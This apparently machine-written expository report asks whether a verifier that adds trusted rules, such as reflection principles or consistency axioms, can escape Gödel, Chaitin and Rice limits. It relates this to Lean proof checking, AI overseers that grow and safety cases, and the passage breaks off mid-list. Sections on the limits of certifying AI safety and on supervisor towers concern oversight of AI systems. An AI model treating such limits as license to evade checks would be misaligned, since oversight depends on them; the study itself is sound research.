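# Can a verifier that keeps extending its own trusted rules escape the limits of a fixed verifier?

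## What a verifier is, and what it means for one to grow

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects claims by stated rules. Some verifiers need only the claim, while others also need a certificate, which is a proof or other record specific to that claim. A program that checks mathematical proofs is a verifier, and so is a panel of engineers that checks reactor designs against a written standard. A verifier is fixed if its rules and its procedure for applying them never change.

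Logicians have known since the 1930s that a fixed verifier for arithmetic leaves some true claims uncertified if its rules accept only truths and can handle both addition and multiplication. One response is to let the verifier grow, with each version approving the rules of the next. Turing's doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), studied this idea for systems of logic. Researchers in AI safety have since proposed something similar for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided, and the written arguments that a system is safe also change from one version to the next. Whether such growth escapes the limits of a fixed verifier is a further question, as is what keeps one bad rule from spoiling every later version.

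### Formal theories and proof checkers

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements, so a program can check it line by line.

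The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication. Seven basic axioms govern these symbols, among them x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. PA adds the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express, but a program can recognise any member by its form.

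Each step in a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 can be checked just by matching symbols against a pattern. In PA's notation, the claim is 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. The axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′, with 0′ for x and 0 for y, gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The axiom x + 0 = x, with 0′ for x, gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ turns (0′ + 0)′ into 0′′, so 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

A proof checker is a program that does this matching. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Every Lean proof must pass a small component called the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the trusted part of the system. The kernel and the axioms are at the centre of Lean's trusted base, meaning the rules, code, people or evidence that users rely on although nothing else in the chain checks them. Lean's users try to shrink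 that base by running other independently written checkers on the same proof.

Such programs can check proofs too long for any person to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof's main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean, and that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under half an hour. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

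A checker certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to read that statement to confirm that it means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

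### Soundness, consistency and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it accepts is true. It is complete for a class of claims if it accepts every true claim in that class. It is consistent if its rules never lead it to accept both a claim and its negation.

The claims "n is prime" and "n is composite" can show how these properties differ. For whole numbers n from 2 upwards, each claim is the negation of the other. A verifier that accepts "n is composite" whenever someone supplies two smaller numbers whose product is n, and accepts nothing else, is sound and consistent. It is incomplete because it never certifies a prime. A verifier that accepts every odd number as prime and every even number as composite is consistent, since it never gives both verdicts on one number, but it is unsound, since it accepts 9 as prime. A verifier that accepts every claim is complete but useless, because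 it accepts the false claims along with the true ones.

A sound verifier is also consistent, because a claim and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent verifier can be unsound, as the odd-and-even verifier shows. Logicians usually call a theory complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A sound theory is complete in this sense exactly when it proves every truth. The odd-and-even verifier is also complete in this sense, because it settles every case, even though it is wrong about 9.

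Inconsistency does more damage to a formal theory than to a human panel. A panel that contradicts itself once may still be reliable on other matters, but in ordinary logic every statement follows from a single contradiction. In July 2026, a published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, exploited a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's axioms or rules. A working verifier's soundness therefore depends on its code as well as its rules.

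### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel published two theorems in 1931 that limit what theories like PA can prove. The first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that any consistent formal theory that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Either the statement or its negation is true, so a sound theory of this kind leaves some truths unproved. The second incompleteness theorem is that no such theory can prove its own consistency.

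Gödel's method gives every formula and every proof in PA a code number, so that "PA has a proof of this formula" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA's language can express. The method then produces a sentence G such that PA proves "G holds if and only if PA has no proof of G". Suppose PA had a proof of G. Checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out in PA, so PA would also prove "PA has a proof of G", and from that and the equivalence it would prove not-G. PA would then prove both G and not-G, making it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

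The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside PA, which proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

Both theorems apply only to theories that contain enough arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is too weak. It is complete, and a program can decide every statement in its language. The theorems also require that a program be able to recognise the theory's axioms. A theory that took every truth about the whole numbers as an axiom would be sound and complete, but no program could recognise its axioms, so nobody could use it as a verifier.

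The theorems still allow every truth to be proved in some theory. PA cannot prove G, but PA with G as an extra axiom proves it in one line. But the enlarged theory has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every consistent extension with recognisable axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories like PA "essentially incomplete" for this reason.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that comes with a formal proof of its consistency. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. The proof needed some assumption of this sort because, by the second theorem, if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove outright that a checker for the whole of its own logic will never accept a contradiction.

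### Three verifiers that grow

In an extension step, a verifier gains a new trusted rule and becomes the next version. For a formal theory, the new rule can be an axiom about the theory's own reliability. This is either a consistency statement or a reflection principle, which is one or more axioms stating that what the theory proves is true. Turing started from a logic L, obtained a more complete logic L′ from it, repeated the step infinitely many times, combined the theorems of all these logics into a new logic, and continued from there. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman (1991) stated the usual reason for trusting the larger theories, which is that accepting the starting theory already implies accepting them.

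An AI overseer is the person, model or combination of both that judges an AI system's work. It grows when people use already trained models to help them judge the next ones. For example, an assistant model might point out flaws in a long computer program so that a person can grade the program more accurately. A new model then learns from those grades and becomes the next assistant.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When developers build a new version of the system, they revise the case, keeping the parts that still hold and adding tests and reasoning for whatever has changed.

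Gödel's theorems apply directly only to the formal theory. Overseers and safety cases rely on judgement and evidence, which can mislead in ways that a correctly checked proof cannot. But as in the growing theory, their later rules depend on verdicts reached under earlier ones.

Whether growth lets a verifier certify more is a separate question from whether its verdicts stay right as it grows. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom lets the theory certify more, and the new verdicts are right because PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers. Adding a theorem that PA already proves is just as safe but certifies nothing new. Adding "PA is inconsistent" also lets the theory prove more, but some of the new theorems are false. For example, the enlarged theory proves that there is a PA proof of 0 = 1, when no such proof exists. The enlarged theory is still consistent, because by the second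 incompleteness theorem PA cannot refute the new axiom. Someone who tested each extension only for contradictions would therefore accept this one.

Once a chain of extensions goes past its finite stages, each theory needs an ordinal notation, a computable description of how far the process has gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that if the starting axioms are true, every theory with a genuine notation is also true. It adds that a program that merely resembles a notation can produce a theory that proves the consistency of a larger theory containing it, in which case both are inconsistent.

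### What growth might buy

If its verdicts stay correct, a verifier might grow by certifying new truths, accepting shorter certificates, or covering new situations. The clearest example of new truths is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent, which proves both that axiom and the sentence G.

The same axiom can also shorten proofs of statements that PA could already prove. One example is the statement "PA has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. PA can prove it by checking every shorter candidate and finding that none works, but that proof takes at least a googolplex of symbols. With the consistency axiom, a short proof is enough, because a PA proof below the limit would make PA inconsistent. Gödel asserted in 1936 that moving to a stronger kind of arithmetic can shorten proofs by more than any computable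 function can bound. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this.

In those cases the stronger theory both shortens proofs and proves new theorems. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic that prove exactly the same theorems. One set includes induction. The other replaces it with a separate axiom for each prime number p, stating that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to p − 1 on division by p. For each i, a test sentence states that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2^i). With induction, the length of the proof grows only as a polynomial in i. Without it, any proof has to include the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2^(i−1)), and that axiom alone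 has more than 2^(2^(i−1)) symbols. For i = 7 this is over 18 quintillion symbols, too many to write out or check, so in practice a verifier without induction cannot certify the sentence, even though a proof exists.

A verifier covers new situations when it can handle claims that its earlier version could not state or assess. In mathematics, new definitions can make this possible without any new axiom. Lean's main library, Mathlib, still lacks definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Xena describes a formal version of the conjecture that takes over 10,000 further lines to state. New definitions can also introduce mistakes. In a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of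 the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Safety cases face the same difficulty when a system gains a new ability. A safety case for a chatbot that only answers questions does not cover a successor that can run programs unattended for several days, so somebody has to decide what would count as evidence about the new ability.

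## What a fixed verifier cannot certify

Gödel's first theorem gives, for each sound theory with enough arithmetic, one truth, G, that the theory cannot prove, but few people would ever need G certified. The limits of a fixed verifier would matter more if they covered many truths, or truths that somebody needs certified. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed verifier cannot certify a very large family of truths about how hard particular strings of 0s and 1s are to describe. Researchers have since tried to draw conclusions about AI systems from such results, with mixed success.

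### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Changing the programming language shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program can include an interpreter for the other language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

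Most strings are complex. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of length n has a complexity of n or more. By the same count, fewer than one in a thousand strings of length n have a complexity below n − 10.

By Chaitin's theorem, every sound theory T has a threshold such that, for any n above it, T cannot prove K(x) > n for any specific string x, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The proof uses a program that generates every possible proof in T, shortest first, checks each one, and prints x when it first finds a proof that K(x) > n for a specific x. This program has to contain T's axioms and rules, which take a fixed number of bits c, and the number n, which takes a small multiple of log n bits. If the search succeeds, K(x) is therefore at most roughly c plus a small multiple of log n. For large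 n that is less than n, so T has proved something false. A sound T cannot do this, so for large n the search never succeeds.

This argument assumes only that T is consistent. T can verify the short program's run step by step and so prove that K(x) < n, which would contradict its own theorem that K(x) > n.

Suppose the axioms, rules and search procedure take 10,000 bits and the number n takes at most 50. Then T cannot prove of any specific string that its complexity is above 20,000. Yet fewer than 1 in 2⁹⁹ of all 20,100-bit strings have a complexity of 20,000 or less. So for almost every string of that length, it is true that the complexity is above 20,000, but T cannot prove it.

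Someone could add one of these statements to T as an axiom, relying on the odds alone. The search program for the enlarged theory would have to contain the new axiom, including all 20,100 bits of x, so the program would grow to about 30,000 bits. The enlarged theory still could not prove that any string has a complexity above about 31,000. But an axiom's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. "PA is consistent" is short and hardly raises this bound, yet adding it to PA makes new theorems provable.

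### Hasan's argument about AI policies

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limit on certifying that a string is complex also applies to certifying that an AI system's behaviour complies with a policy. In his model, an instance x is a string that encodes an input z, the system's output y and a policy Π. For a self-driving car, z might give the positions and speeds of nearby objects, y a braking command, and Π a minimum stopping distance. The statement P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. A verifier is a sound theory T together with a checker that takes a statement and a candidate proof, and accepts if the proof is valid in T.

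Hasan assumes that compliant instances are plentiful, a condition he calls richness: for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant instance of each such length has a complexity of m − d or more. His theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n". He concludes that, for any given bound, no fixed sound verifier can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds it.

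Hasan's theorem is correct, but the corollary does not follow from it. A theory that proves "x complies and K(x) > n" also proves "K(x) > n" alone, and Chaitin's theorem already rules out such a proof. Hasan's theorem would therefore still hold if "x complies" were replaced with "x = x". To certify an instance, a verifier only needs to prove that x complies, and that proof need not mention complexity.

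A small example shows that the corollary is false as well as unsupported. Let the output y be a single bit, with 1 meaning "brake", and let the policy require y to be 1 whenever the first bit of z is 1, meaning "obstacle ahead". Suppose that x consists of a k-bit code for the policy, then z, then y. Of the strings that begin with the policy's code, three quarters comply, so richness holds with d = k + 1. A program can decide compliance by checking two bits after the code. PA can reproduce any such finite calculation, so it proves "x complies" for every compliant x, including those whose high complexity PA cannot prove. The same is true of any policy that a program can decide. Hasan's example of a minimum stopping distance is such a policy, provided the recorded input contains the quantities needed to calculate the distance.

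Hasan's remedy is to attach to each instance a proof that it complies, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. But his definition of a verifier already includes a checker that takes a proof as input. The original verifier therefore already accepts any x that T can prove complies, and for any other x there is no proof in T to attach. The proposal does help in practice, because the system's builder finds the proof instead of the checker, and modern cryptographic proofs are quick to check. But it doesn't make any new claims certifiable unless the attached proofs use a stronger theory, and accepting those would be an extension step.

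### Rice's theorem and truths that no program can list

The case for limits on safety verification is stronger for claims about everything a program might ever do than for claims about one recorded input and output. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's description. For instance, it is easy to decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

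The proof builds on Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program D could decide some property of behaviour. Suppose also that a program F has this property and that programs that never halt on any input lack it. To find out whether a program M halts, we could write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, does whatever F does. The new program has the property if and only if M halts, so we could use D to decide whether M halts. If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

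Every sound verifier fails to certify some programs that never halt. Suppose one had a certificate for each of them. Then anyone could find out whether a program M halts by running M while searching through all possible certificates that it never halts, since eventually either M would halt or a certificate would turn up. This contradicts Turing's proof that no program can decide halting. A sound verifier misses infinitely many of these programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to its rules would produce a sound verifier that misses none. Rice's theorem alone does not show that a verifier misses any particular kind of truth, because a verifier with certificates does not have to decide every case. For example, every program that halts has a certificate, namely a record of its run, even though no program can decide halting.

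The same reasoning applies to any class of truths that no program can list exactly. A program can list everything a fixed verifier accepts by trying every claim with every possible certificate. If the verifier is sound, this list contains only truths, so it must omit some truths in the class. The argument needs no assumption about complexity, and it holds even if the verifier gets a certificate with each claim and has unlimited time. It covers claims that a program never enters a harmful state, which in general no finite run can prove, although a run that reaches such a state disproves them.

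Gumbau Mezquita argues that the limit remains even though real computers have finite memory and could in principle be checked exhaustively. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For every machine M, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete halting run of M, and some finite structure satisfies that sentence exactly when M halts. A program can check any one finite structure, but no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, since such a list would identify all the machines that never halt, which no program can do. A guarantee for one computer of known size is therefore possible in principle, but no verifier can give every true guarantee that covers all finite sizes. Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify themselves and to towers of AI supervisors, and concludes that only a system whose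 behaviour has stopped changing can be certified as permanently safe.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe, but developers may not need one. They can write programs in a restricted style that makes safety proofs easier to find, and refuse to run any program or install any modification without a proof. This policy rejects many safe programs, but it is sound, and Rice's theorem does not imply that the programs it accepts are useless.

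### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025; FORC 2026) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. In their definitions, a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". People trust it if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. For a given system, they construct a specific problem that it cannot solve but people who trust it can.

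The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Given a program, A answers "well-behaved" (meaning the program halts on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Consider a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it returns 0 and halts. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "well-behaved", because the program would then loop forever. So A gives another answer, and the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that the program is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish, by having the program check a written record of A's run instead of running A.

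In this report's terms, an accurate system is a sound verifier, and trusting it means adopting the axiom that it is sound. The people's advantage comes entirely from that axiom, and it disappears if the axiom is false. If A did output "well-behaved", the program would loop forever, and everyone who trusted A would have a "proof" that it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that people reason better than machines in general. They note that developers could build a system A′ that solves the problem designed for A, but the same construction then yields a new problem for A′.

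The definition of human-level reasoning is strict, since a system fails it by missing one self-referential program even if it solves everything else. The limit still holds when the accuracy requirement is relaxed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities of halting need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. For each such system, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. Another version of the theorem replaces halting with never entering a harmful state, assuming that the system itself always finishes and never enters one.

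### Three ceilings

All these limits concern truths that a verifier cannot certify even with unlimited time and certificates of any length. In practice a verifier can fail much earlier, either because a certificate exists but is too long for anyone to produce or check, or because the verifier's rules cannot express the claim. Easing one of these three kinds of limit may not ease the others.

Another of Panigrahy and Sharan's results shows that a verifier can fail only because the certificate it needs is too long. Fix a number of steps N, and consider a program S that runs A on the question "Does S halt within N steps?" S halts if A answers no, and otherwise runs forever. If A answered no with more than a few steps to spare, S would halt within N steps and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for almost N steps or answer "don't know". People who assume that A is accurate can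 prove with a proof of fixed length that S does not halt within N steps, however large N is. Without that assumption, a record of S's first N steps would still be a certificate, but if N is 10¹⁰⁰, the record is too long for anyone to write down.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that the limit on provable truths need not be the one that matters. Lean's rules are strong. Hales cites a 1997 result by B. Werner that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, translates into the kind of type theory Lean is based on. De Moura describes how Lean's kernel is still being renovated, so it is a fixed verifier only within a given version. But Alpöge's 17-million-line proof needed no axiom beyond Lean's standard ones. Mathematicians had lacked a certificate, and once they had one, a small kernel could check it with its existing rules.

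In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities gave four grounds for certifying the result:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof. They worked from an inert file, so malicious code in the original sources could not have interfered.

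Even this successful check hit the other two ceilings on a small scale. Sutherland records that a checker called lean4lean accepted 175,182 of the proof's 175,187 modules with its default settings. The other five exceeded its step limit and passed with a higher one. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 returned no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche, which did support it, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 processor threads.

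The length of a certificate also depends on who writes it. On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels in his check accepted it. The theorems and axioms were unchanged, so the reduction came from better proof writing, not from any growth in the verifier.

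Other proofs are testing what current checkers can handle. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that the present method of running external checkers will not scale that far. The remedies he lists, more compact files and checkers that recheck only what has changed, do not require a new axiom.

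A checker can also accept a proof of something other than what people wanted to know. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the code compiles could easily have assumed so.

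*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Such a mismatch does not invalidate the Lean theorem, provided that its formal statement is right, but the Lean check then gives no assurance about the written proof. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is a single short definition that experts had already read. Writing a readable account of the proof is a separate task, and Rubinstein's draft, which had reached 265 pages by November 22, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

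Safety claims are often harder to state than theorems. A verifier for the braking policy above can certify every compliant command, but it cannot express the claim that the car will stop in time on ice, because its language has no term for friction. Adding an axiom that the verifier's existing rules are sound would not supply that term. Somebody would have to add the term and rules for using it.

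## What adding reflection principles to a theory achieves

Adding an axiom that says a theory is reliable may make it possible to prove a claim that the theory can state but not prove. How much such axioms add depends on which kind logicians choose, how often they extend the theory this way and how they describe the theory that the axiom is about. With a suitable description, a series of these extensions can prove any truth of arithmetic, but recognising a suitable description requires knowing that truth.

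### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

Gödel's coding turns "the theory T has a proof of φ" into a statement about numbers, Prov_T(φ) for short. The signs ¬, → and ∀x stand for "not", "if … then" and "for every number x". Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, defines three ways to extend T:

- **The consistency statement**, Con(T), is ¬Prov_T(0 = 1). In words, T has no proof of 0 = 1.
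- **Local reflection**, Rfn(T), consists of the axioms Prov_T(φ) → φ, one for each sentence φ. In words, if T proves this sentence, it is true.
- **Uniform reflection**, RFN(T), consists of the axioms ∀x (Prov_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x) with a variable. In words, whenever T proves that a particular number has the property φ, that number does have it.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) explains that the language of arithmetic needs an extra symbol for truth to express the simpler option, a single axiom stating that everything T proves is true. Without that symbol, the language can still define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. *Truth and Turing*, a paper on Turing's thesis, points out that a single sentence can therefore express reflection up to a fixed level.

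Uniform reflection includes local reflection, because a sentence is a formula in which x does not appear. Local reflection implies consistency, because one of its axioms is Prov_T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, T cannot prove it.

Consistency is a much weaker guarantee than local reflection. For example, the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a false sentence, so one of its local reflection axioms is false.

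By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, PA proves the local reflection axiom Prov_PA(φ) → φ only if it already proves φ, so the reflection axioms it does prove are useless. If PA proves this axiom, then PA + ¬φ proves that PA has no proof of φ. This means PA + ¬φ proves its own consistency, since adding ¬φ to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves φ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So PA + ¬φ is inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

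Uniform reflection also lets a theory go from the provability of every case to the general statement. For each number n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code a PA proof of Gödel's sentence G, but it cannot prove that no number codes such a proof. If a theory proves that, for every number n, T proves φ(n), then uniform reflection for T lets it conclude ∀x φ(x). Local reflection provides a separate axiom for each case, and a finite proof can use only finitely many of them.

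### The first stages

Let S(0) be PA, let S(1) be PA + Con(PA), and let each later stage S(n+1) be S(n) + Con(S(n)).

S(1) proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. The axioms of S(1) are true because PA's are, so S(1) is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove Con(S(1)). S(2) proves Con(S(1)), and the same argument shows that every later stage is stronger than the one before.

S(1) is inconsistent exactly if PA proves ¬Con(PA), so the new axiom Con(S(1)) states that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This is a stronger claim than Con(PA), because a consistent theory can wrongly prove itself inconsistent.

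A single extension by local reflection proves everything in this sequence. PA + Rfn(PA) proves Con(PA), as shown above. It also has the axiom that if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) is true. Together, these imply that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), which is exactly Con(S(1)). The same reasoning applied to the sentence "Con(PA) and Con(S(1)) are not both true" gives Con(S(2)), and so on for every finite stage.

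### Past the finite stages

The next theory, S(ω), has all the axioms of S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on. Any proof in S(ω) is finite, so it uses axioms from only finitely many stages and is already a proof in some S(n). S(ω) is therefore consistent. It proves Con(S(n)) for each n, but it cannot prove Con(S(ω)), so S(ω+1) = S(ω) + Con(S(ω)) is stronger still.

Ordinals are positions in a line that can continue past infinitely many places. The first position after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The next position after all of these is ω·2. The first position after ω·2, ω·3, ω·4 and so on is ω², and the first after ω, ω², ω³ and so on is ω^ω. When ordinals number the stages of a theory's extension, a stage with an immediate predecessor adds an axiom about that predecessor, and a stage without one, such as ω or ω·2, is the union of all earlier stages.

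The later theories are true because ordinals are well-ordered, which means that no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. If some stage had a false axiom, an earlier stage would have to prove something false, and so would have a false axiom too. Repeating this argument would eventually lead to a false axiom in PA, but PA's axioms are all true.

Past ω, however, the rule for building stages is ambiguous. Con(S(ω)) has to be a statement of arithmetic, so it has to refer to S(ω) through a program that lists its axioms. Many programs list the same axioms, so the rule does not determine which theory S(ω+1) is, as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*. Turing had already shown in the 1930s that the choice of program can change what S(ω+1) proves, even though it does not change what S(ω) proves.

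An ordinal notation settles the choice by specifying a program. In Stephen Kleene's system, called O, the notations are whole numbers:

- 0 denotes the ordinal 0.
- If d denotes an ordinal, 2^d denotes the next one.
- If program number e outputs an endless sequence of notations, each built up from the one before, then 3·5^e denotes the first ordinal beyond them all.

The first five ordinals therefore have only one notation each, namely 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16. But ω has infinitely many, one for each program that outputs a suitable sequence. To know that 3·5^e is a notation, one must know that program e gives a suitable output for every input. Turing used a different but related system and proved that no general method can determine which of its formulas represent ordinals.

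### Turing's completeness theorem

A property P is checkable if a program can decide, for any given number, whether the number has it. Many famous claims have the form "all numbers have P" for a checkable P. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, with P(x) meaning that x does not encode a counterexample. Turing showed in a 1939 paper that every true statement of this form has a proof at stage ω+1, for some notation for ω+1. A program can compute that notation from the statement. Turing worked with the system of *Principia Mathematica* and a form of local reflection, but the argument needs only consistency statements and also works from PA.

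The proof of the theorem, which seems to overcome incompleteness for a large class of truths one step past the first limit, relies on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple form of the trick that needs no ordinals. Let PA* be the theory whose axioms are "the usual axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if some number lacks P". A program can list these axioms without knowing whether every number has P. It prints the axioms of PA one at a time and, in between, tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for P. If it finds a number that lacks P, it also prints 0 = 1.

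If every number has P, the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. If some number lacked P, 0 = 1 would be an axiom of PA*, and PA* would be inconsistent. So if PA* is consistent, every number has P. PA can prove this implication, which means that PA + Con(PA*) proves that every number has P.

But one must already know that all numbers have P to know that PA* is just PA. Without that knowledge, believing that PA is consistent gives no reason to accept Con(PA*). PA proves that Con(PA*) is equivalent to "PA is consistent and all numbers have P", so the new axiom contains the statement it was supposed to establish. If some number lacks P, adding the axiom makes the theory inconsistent, because PA can prove by calculation that this number lacks P and therefore that PA* is inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom.

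Turing's own proof needs stage ω+1 because ω is the first position with more than one notation, and so the first that can be described in an unusual way. The proof uses a program e that can refer to its own code. On input n, e checks whether 0, 1, …, n all have P. If they do, it outputs the notation for n. If not, it outputs a notation for the position just after the limit that e is meant to define.

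If all numbers have P, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 3·5^e is a genuine notation for ω. If some number lacks P, the sequence loops back on itself. The limit theory then contains a theory that proves the limit theory's consistency, so both are inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning. The next stage has an axiom stating that the limit theory is consistent, so that stage proves that all numbers have P. Walsh observes that the proof does not use the consistency axioms collected at the finite stages.

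Turing wrote that his completeness theorem was "of no value" for finding out what is true. It shows that his system can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, if true, but the proof requires accepting a certain formula as an ordinal notation, which already assumes Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Feferman's results on local and uniform reflection

Turing expected his system to prove every true statement of the more complex form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", but he could not show that it did. One statement of this form is the claim that a certain program halts on every input, where y encodes a complete run on input x. Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962) showed that local reflection, which Turing had used, is not enough to prove all of these truths, but that uniform reflection proves them and every other truth of arithmetic.

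For both consistency and local reflection, the sentences provable at some stage, along some notation in O, are exactly those that follow from PA plus all true statements of the form "all numbers have P". Turing's theorem shows that the progressions reach at least this far. To see that they go no further, suppose that everything an earlier stage T proves follows from PA and such truths. The next stage adds axioms of the form Prov_T(φ) → φ, and there are two cases:

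- If T proves φ, then φ follows from PA and such truths, and so does the axiom.
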